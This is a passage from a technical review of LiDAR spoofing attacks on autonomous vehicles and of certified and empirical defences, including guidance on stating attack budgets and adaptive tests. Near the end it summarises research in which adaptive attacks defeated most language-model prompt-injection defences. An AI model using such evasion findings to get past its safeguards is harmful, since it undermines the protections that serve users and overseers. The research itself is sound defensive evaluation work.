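| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | deleted | 50 | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | deleted | 100 | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | deleted | 150 | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointCert, m = 400 | 10,000 | any mixture | 50 | 0.5% | 79% |
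| PointGuard, k = 256 | 10,000 | any mixture | 50 | 0.5% | 0% |

Without a defence, moving 30 points reduced the accuracy of PointNet, a standard classifier, to 0%. On the larger clouds, adding or moving one point out of 10,000 substantially lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy.

PointGuard's certified results for deletion are close to what an uncertified defence achieved in practice. DUP-Net, which discards outlying points before classifying the rest, was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accurate after one attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues cite another attack that often succeeds despite DUP-Net.

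PointGuard scores 0% in the last row because of the choice of k. With 256 points in each subsample, q falls below one half once an attacker has moved about 27 of the 10,000 points, and then no lead is large enough for a guarantee. Zhang, Jia and colleagues chose 256 so that both defences would be about equally accurate without an attack. A smaller k tolerates more altered points, but in their tests it made PointGuard much less accurate on ordinary clouds. The comparison is fair for defences of similar accuracy, but it doesn't show that PointGuard can never certify 50 points in a cloud of 10,000.

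In tests that deleted thousands of points, PointGuard kept higher accuracy than PointCert. PointGuard's subsamples still contain k points each, while PointCert's groups shrink until the classifier can no longer recognise them. This matters for LiDAR because removal attacks typically delete most of an object's points.

### What a denser cloud changes

PointGuard's condition depends almost entirely on the altered share of the cloud, r/n. With k = 16, 40 altered points in a cloud of 1,000 give:

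q ≈ (1 − 40/1,000)^16 = 0.96^16 ≈ 0.52

With 80 altered points in 2,000, q is again about 0.52. The certificate covers twice as many altered points in the denser cloud, but still only 4% of the total. In both cases, the winning label needs a lead of about 96 percentage points.

If the attacker's count stays at 40 while the cloud doubles to 2,000 points, q rises to about 0.72 and the required lead falls to about 55 percentage points. Higher density therefore strengthens the guarantee against an attacker with a fixed number of points, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the sensor's firings.

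Even a unanimous vote guarantees the result against only a limited number of altered points. For moved points, q has to stay above one half, which limits r/n to about 0.69/k, or roughly 4.2% when k is 16. In a cloud of 2,048 points, that is about 86 points. The limit is about 90 for added points and about 630 for deleted points.

PointCert's formula does not include the number of points in the cloud. With 400 groups, the guarantee covers at most 200 added or deleted points, or 100 moved ones, even when the vote is unanimous, and this holds for a cloud of 10,000 points or 20,000. A denser cloud puts more points in each group, which should make the votes more accurate, but the developer has to use more groups to raise the maximum. Going from 10,000 points in 400 groups to 20,000 points in 800 groups keeps about 25 points in each group and doubles the maximum, which remains 2% of the cloud for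 added or deleted points.

### Certified counts against measured budgets

An average KITTI car 5 to 10 metres away returns 2,040 points, almost exactly as many as each of PointGuard's test clouds contains. The ceiling of about 86 moved points is well below the 200 that attackers controlled in 2020 and the more than 6,000 measured since. At 20 to 25 metres, where a car returns about 208 points, the ceiling drops to 8.

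PointGuard's limit is also too low when measured as a share of points. It is about 4.2% for moved points, far below the 25% of firings that attackers controlled on the VLP-16 in 2020 and the later figure of 98.5%.

The guarantee might be useful on a sensor that already rejects most foreign pulses. At the Hesai XT32's average share of 2.1%, PointGuard would need a lead of about 58 percentage points. A good classifier might achieve that on many objects, though the share on a single object could be higher than this average.

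An attacker who can alter more points than the certified limit won't necessarily succeed. The proofs assume that the attacker can put points anywhere, but a real attacker can move a point only along its laser ray. A certificate that accounted for this restriction might cover more altered points.

The test objects also differ from objects on a road. ModelNet40's points cover the whole surface of a computer model, including sides that a LiDAR could not scan from one position. Both teams tested scans of real objects too, one version of which included background points, but none of these tests used road scenes.

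### Limits on distance instead of number

Some certificates hold up to a limit on how far points move, rather than how many change. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents one called FreqCert. It sorts points into 32 overlapping groups of 128 points by their role in the object's shape, from broad outline to fine detail, and takes a vote across the groups.

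On ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, FreqCert still certified some objects at a total movement of 0.12 units, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points move. If an object two units across represents a car 4 metres long, 0.12 units is 24 centimetres if only one point moves, or about 7.5 millimetres per point if all 1,024 move equally. LiDAR spoofing can move points by metres, so this guarantee covers small distortions rather than typical spoofing.

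The proof bounds how many points can switch groups, but the classifier also receives slightly different coordinates for points that stay in the same group. The guarantee holds only if those small shifts do not change the classifier's votes.

Other researchers analyse the network itself, layer by layer, to bound its possible outputs. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to small versions of PointNet, one of which takes only 16 points as input. It allows each coordinate to shift by 0.005. These methods are hard to scale to the large networks that vehicles use.

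### Why detection is harder to certify

A detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. A classifier that must choose one of 40 object labels has no output for "no object", so its certificate does not cover a false car on an empty road.

Sampling from a whole frame also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a frame contains 100,000 points, of which 200 belong to a car. To keep 16 of the car's points on average, each subsample would need about 8,000 points. Each altered point would then have an 8% chance of being in any one subsample. With nine altered points anywhere in the frame, more than half the subsamples would contain at least one, so PointGuard's condition for moved points could not hold.

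Voting works well only if the classifier can recognise an object from very few points, such as 16 in PointGuard or about 25 in PointCert. In a detector, that ability also makes sparse, injected false cars more likely to succeed, so a useful certificate for detection would have to cover false objects as well as missed ones.

### Certificates for cameras combined with LiDAR

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest published certificate for 3D detection. It certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, using scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The method adds random noise to both inputs many times, takes the median of the detector's outputs, and then calculates a lower bound on the detector's confidence and on the overlap between its box and the true one.

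The best result for a rotated car was certified detection in 100% of cases, while the corresponding figure for overlap was about 53%. However, the certificate covers only rotations of the car ahead and changes in its distance, where both sensors observe the same real car in a new position. It does not cover an attacker who adds or removes LiDAR points, which creates a mismatch between the sensors. The proof also assumes a limit on how sharply the sensor data change as the car moves, an assumption Huang and colleagues checked by experiment.

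Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) do count altered data in *MMCert*, but for a different task. Their system uses a camera image and a LiDAR depth image to decide which camera pixels show drivable road. Like PointGuard, it votes over random subsamples, but it samples each sensor's data separately. In tests on KITTI's road scenes, each subsample kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels out of 465,750 each.

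The same kind of condition limits the guarantee. Even if every vote agreed, it could cover at most about 320 altered depth pixels if the camera image is untouched, or about 32 in each image if the attacker altered both equally. The larger number is less than 0.1% of the depth image. KITTI's sensor also produces far fewer points than the depth image has pixels, so if software fills the gaps, one false LiDAR point could alter several pixels.

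Wang and colleagues found that it helps to take fewer samples from the sensor that the attacker can alter more. For LiDAR spoofing, that means relying more on the camera, as long as the system still works well without an attack.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists MMCert as a certified defence for combined sensors. It describes a 2026 defence for camera-LiDAR detectors as moderating the input, with no certificate. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds on a camera's position and orientation relative to a target of known shape, but does not use LiDAR.

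For full LiDAR scenes, researchers still measure robustness rather than prove it. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares detectors on nuScenes, recorded with 32 channels, and Waymo, recorded with 64. Detectors were more fragile to missing points on the sparser data, but the denser data did not protect them against attacks that slightly shifted points. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of density.

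## How to state what a defence withstands

A defence's success rate is hard to interpret without the test conditions. Sun and colleagues and *Shadow-Catcher* stated most of these conditions, but a reader who sees only the success rates cannot tell which sensor, distance or attacker they apply to.

### What a claim has to name

The table lists the conditions that affected results in published tests and, for each one, the mistake a reader could make if a claim left it out.

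| What to name | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The sensor used for the budget and the sensor used for the density | Comparing 200 points measured on a 16-channel sensor with a car's 2,000 points on a 64-channel one |
| The number of points and the share of firings | Assuming that an attacker gains nothing when the sensor has more channels |
| The width of the attacked sector | Counting points that cannot land on the object |
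| Placement error, and whether the attacker can choose distances | Treating randomly scattered points as if they could form a car |
| The class of object | Applying a result for cars to pedestrians, who return far fewer points |
| The distance to the object | Relying on a check where a real object returns no more points than the attacker controls |
| The detector, its training data and its threshold | Crediting the defence when the detector was already hard to fool |
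| What the attacker knows and can change | Mistaking resistance to an old attack for resistance to a new one |
| Injection or removal | Using a check for false objects as protection for hidden ones |
| The false-alarm rate, per object or per frame | Overlooking real objects that the defence rejects |
| Single frames or a driving outcome | Reading a missed detection as a crash, or a correct one as a safe stop |
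| The date of the measured budget | Treating an old laboratory limit as a current one |

A claim that gives only the width of the attacked sector can mislead. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, CenterPoint missed nearly every targeted car when the simulated attack covered 20°, but only 77% of them when it covered 60°. The wider attack was weaker because it removed 90% of the points in its sector, while the narrower one removed them all.

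How a false object moves also matters. With 500 to 1,000 points, a false car fooled CenterPoint in 32% of cases when it stood still on the road, but in only 10% when it kept a constant distance from the moving vehicle.

A defence's false-alarm rate, the share of real cars it rejects, is more useful than its precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, because precision depends on how many false cars the test contains. Sun and colleagues reported a precision of at least 99.5% for CARLO, but their KITTI test contained far more false cars than any road would. Suppose a check rejects 5 of 1,000 real cars and 950 of 1,000 false ones. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% and its precision is about 99.5%. If only one car in 10,000 were false, the false-alarm rate would still be 0.5%, but the check would reject more than 50 real cars for every false one it caught.

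### Two published claims, rewritten

The abstract of the CARLO paper reports that the defence reduces the mean attack success rate to 5.5%. A full statement of this claim would include its conditions.

In tests published in 2020, CARLO reduced the mean success rate of injected cars from about 80% to about 5.5% on three detectors: the public version of Apollo 5.0, and PointPillars and PointRCNN trained on KITTI. The researchers digitally inserted the false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead in single frames from a 64-channel HDL-64E. Each false car had at most 200 points within 10°. They had measured that limit on a 16-channel VLP-16, where 200 points was 25% of the firings in that sector. At 200 points, the success rate was below 9.5%. An attacker who knew how CARLO worked, but could only move the false car as a whole, also failed. At least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO rejected were false, and the real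 cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. The researchers examined placement error only without CARLO running, and did not test removal attacks, pedestrians or driving outcomes. They expect CARLO to fail against stronger attackers, such as one who can inject about 1,500 points.

This version is longer, but it keeps everything the tests showed. It leaves out the claim in the paper's introduction that the physical patterns behind CARLO are "highly difficult, if not impossible, for attackers to break", because the paper's discussion of limitations contradicts it.

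*Shadow-Catcher* claims more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and also claims robustness against attackers who try to discredit real objects. The two results come from different kinds of evidence, so the rewritten claim has to state them separately.

In tests presented in 2021, the scoring stage of Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of injected objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real ones. The tests used 600 single frames from KITTI, recorded with an HDL-64E, each with one false car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. The researchers made the false objects from three recorded ones, with at most 200 points within 10°, a limit taken from earlier work on the VLP-16. They did not adapt the false objects to the defence. The bounding boxes came from hand labels, not a detector, and the researchers chose the alarm threshold on the same scenes. In a separate calculation,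 an attacker who knew the second-stage classifier needed at least 200 points to make it reject a real object with an empty shadow. The researchers inferred from average point counts that the check works up to 10 metres against an attacker limited to 200 points. They did not test removal attacks or driving outcomes.

In the paper's threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of both the detector and the defence, but the researchers used that knowledge only in the calculation about discrediting real objects. The attacks in the test that produced the 94% did not use it.

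### Success curves and failure points

Both claims still depend on a single budget of 200 points. A curve of success against budget is more informative. For an attacker who can use up to k points, define:

S(k) = share of test cases in which the best available attack with at most k points succeeds

The failure point is the smallest k at which S(k) exceeds the rate the developer will accept. If that rate is 10%, CARLO had not failed at 200 points, where its published curve ends. Its failure point is somewhere above 200, but these tests don't show whether it is 250 points or 1,500. If the acceptable rate is 5%, CARLO failed at or below 200 points, because the mean rate of 5.5% is possible only if the rate exceeded 5% at some budgets.

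The mean is hard to interpret because it covers false cars of 5 to 200 points, including many small ones that would rarely have worked even without a defence. An attacker who can inject 200 points has no reason to use 10, so the rate at the largest budget, below 9.5%, is the better guide to what such an attacker could achieve.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have used such curves for years, with the budget measured as how much an attacker may alter the pixels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against this budget and argues that the curves are better than either accuracy at one budget or the median change needed to fool a model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also treats the whole curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness, but notes that real attacks only estimate it, so a stronger attack might move the curve.

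Curves can also cross, so a detector that outperforms another at one budget may do worse than it at a different budget. The table shows how often false cars that moved with the vehicle fooled four of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Detector | 100–200 points | 300–500 points | 500–1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHiM | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| CenterPoint | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| LoGoNet | 11% | 13% | 12% |
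| MSF, eight frames | 14% | 31% | 39% |

PHiM was the hardest to fool with 100 to 200 points, but with 500 to 1,000 it was fooled about twice as often as CenterPoint or LoGoNet. Anyone worried about a stronger attacker would have chosen the wrong detector if they had tested only with 100 to 200 points.

CenterPoint's results also dip slightly at the highest budget. The best available attack cannot do worse with a larger budget, since an attacker with 1,000 points could use only 400 of them. The dip may be chance, or the larger false cars may not have been the most effective ones. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends checking that attack success rises with the budget. It also recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds every time. A curve that stays low at every budget may only mean that the test attack was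 poor.

For LiDAR, the curve needs a second scale that shows the share of firings the attacker controls. An attacker who can inject 200 points controls a quarter of the firings in a 10° sector on a VLP-16, but only about 5% on an HDL-64E. Without the second scale, two laboratories could report the same budget for attackers of very different strength.

### The case for a fixed budget

There is still a good argument for keeping one budget, because readers cannot compare defences if every research group chooses its own. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini criticises researchers who rank defences by success rates from different tests, and compares this to ranking two image classifiers by their accuracy on different sets of images. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were at least both tested against the standard 200-point attacker. Measuring a full curve also takes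 more computing time than testing one budget, and more laboratory time if the tests use a real laser.

Results for the same attack budget are comparable only if the studies also use the same scenes, detectors and definition of success. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were tested with the same budget, but their headline figures cannot be ranked because the CARLO study reported how often a false car survived, while the Shadow-Catcher study reported how accurately the defence classified shadows.

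Testing at a fixed budget also shows which defence did better in the test, but not what a vehicle can withstand. Later studies kept using the 200-point limit after the strongest attackers could inject more. If each study had reported a curve of defence performance against the number of injected points, readers could have looked up the new budget when Sato and colleagues published it, provided the curve extended that far.

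The two approaches are compatible. Zhang and colleagues test all nine detectors on the same scenes with three fixed ranges of injected points, which keeps the comparison fair and gives a rough curve. They have also released the code that generates the tests, so others can add higher budgets as attacks improve. This seems the best arrangement so far, but their highest range stops at 1,000 points, well below what researchers have injected into real sensors. They leave tests with real equipment to future work.

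### What ten trials can show

Sato and colleagues ran ten simulated drives for each sensor and starting distance. With the Hesai XT32, which marks its pulses, the vehicle never hit the parked car. However, a vehicle with a small risk of collision could easily complete ten drives without one.

If the true collision rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is:

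p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, this gives an upper limit of about 26% at 95% one-sided confidence. The result is therefore compatible with any collision rate from zero to about one drive in four.

More trials narrow the range slowly. It takes 59 trials without a collision to rule out a collision rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. For small rates, 3 divided by the number of collision-free trials is close to the highest rate that they leave possible.

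The XT32 had no collisions in 70 attacked drives across seven starting distances. Combining all 70 drives lowers the upper limit on its collision risk to about 4%, but this assumes the same risk at every distance. With the other sensors, the risk rose steeply as the attack started earlier. Every attack on those sensors caused a collision at starting distances of 18 to 20 metres. The XT32's 30 drives at those distances give an upper limit of about 9.5%, which is still strong evidence that it did better, though not that its risk was zero.

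Smaller differences are more easily explained by chance. When the attack began at 15 metres, flooding caused collisions in nine of ten drives with the VLP-32C and six of ten with the Helios. If both sensors had the same true collision rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time, so these trials don't show that the Helios was safer.

The calculation covers only the scenario the researchers repeated. In each drive, the vehicle approached one parked car at 40 kilometres an hour, and the starting positions varied by no more than a metre, so even a thousand such drives would provide no evidence about results on a curve or with a pedestrian.

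A claim should also give the number of separate attack patterns, because a large number of test frames can conceal a small sample of patterns. Sun and colleagues used a real laser to produce two false cars, one of 140 points and one of 47, and inserted the recordings into KITTI's 7,481 training and validation scenes. They report success rates of 87.68% on Apollo 5.0, 98.12% on PointPillars and 74.91% on PointRCNN. These rates come from thousands of scenes but only two laser-made patterns, and they might be quite different for a third.

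### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of the advice on adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is the usual starting point. According to its checklist, researchers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and attack the complete system instead of one part of it. They should also report accuracy without an attack.

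For defences that reject inputs, such as CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, the checklist calls for a ROC curve, which plots the share of false objects caught against the share of real objects wrongly rejected at every possible threshold. *Shadow-Catcher* includes one, with an area under the curve of 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen false object scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A carmaker could use such a curve to choose a threshold with fewer false alarms and see how many more attacks would get through.

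An adaptive test can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. The adaptive attack on CARLO may have been too weak because the attacker knew the defence but could not change the arrangement of the points. A claim about what a defence withstands should state both what the attacker knew and what they were free to change.

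Later research on language models reached the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop users or hidden instructions from making a model misbehave. Attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

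These percentages do not apply to LiDAR, because someone attacking a language model can write any text and try again thousands of times, while a spoofing attacker is limited by optics, timing and a moving target. But the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is a good reason to doubt a LiDAR defence that has faced only recorded or standard false cars. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that fixed attacks provide a baseline but can make a defence look more secure than it is.

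Two papers show how to state the conditions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the defence's inputs and decision rules, has no access to the model's internal values, and gets up to ten rounds of attempts. A LiDAR study could specify the same details, including how many attempts the attacker gets before the vehicle has passed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out in advance which defences to test, what to measure and what each result would mean. Its measures include extra processing time and how much useful work the system still does. Processing time would have been an important measure for ADoPT, the history check that took 2.1 seconds a frame.

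Even a well-designed adaptive test shows only that the attacks tried did not work. Certificates avoid this limitation, but so far they cover isolated objects and few altered points.

### Which limits expire

A claim is easier to keep up to date if it includes the reason the attacker could not do more. Some limits come from physics, such as the number of firings in a sector and the distance error that each nanosecond of timing error causes. These limits stay valid over time, although the number of firings depends on the sensor and its settings.

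Other limits come from the attacker's equipment, and better equipment can remove them at any time, as happened to the 200-point ceiling within three years. Precision has improved much less than the point count. Sun and colleagues could control points to within about 10 centimetres, and Sato and colleagues later measured a similar error within a frame. Claims about a defence that relies on this error should also be dated, because no physical law prevents an attacker from being more precise.

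The researchers injected few false points into the Ouster OS1-32 because they had no suitable laser at its wavelength. A sensor's protective features can also fail when someone finds a way around them, as happened with Hesai's pulse marking.

Limits set by a test's design do not constrain a real attacker. In the CARLO test, the researchers chose to place the false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, so the result at 20 metres is unknown. Only a new test can remove such a limit, however much time passes.

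An attacker may also inject points without using light. Zhang and colleagues cite *PhantomLidar*, in which Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) injected 16,000 points through electromagnetic interference. A claim should therefore name the method of attack, because a point budget measured with a laser does not show how many points an attacker can inject through electromagnetic interference.

### Feasibility ratings and vehicle approval

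ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, already has engineers rate the feasibility of each possible attack as high, medium, low or very low. They combine this rating with the severity of the possible harm to determine the level of risk.

The standard allows several rating methods. One is based on five factors: the time, expertise, product knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity an attack requires. Better spoofing equipment would affect this rating if it became easier to obtain or use. A simpler method is based only on how close the attacker has to be, so an increase from 200 false points to 6,000 would leave the rating unchanged. The five-factor method therefore seems more suitable for LiDAR spoofing. Neither method produces a point budget, so engineers still have to take one from measurements.

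UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including European Union members. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. To get a vehicle type approved, it must then assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test that they work. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of false points to test a LiDAR defence against, or a pass mark, so manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what to test.

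After approval, manufacturers must keep the risk assessment current, monitor for new attacks, check whether their protections still work, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. They can check a protection when the claim for it states the attacker's point budget, the sensor and the date. For example, a manufacturer that had relied on the 200-point limit for a sensor like the VLP-16 would have had to reconsider it in 2023.
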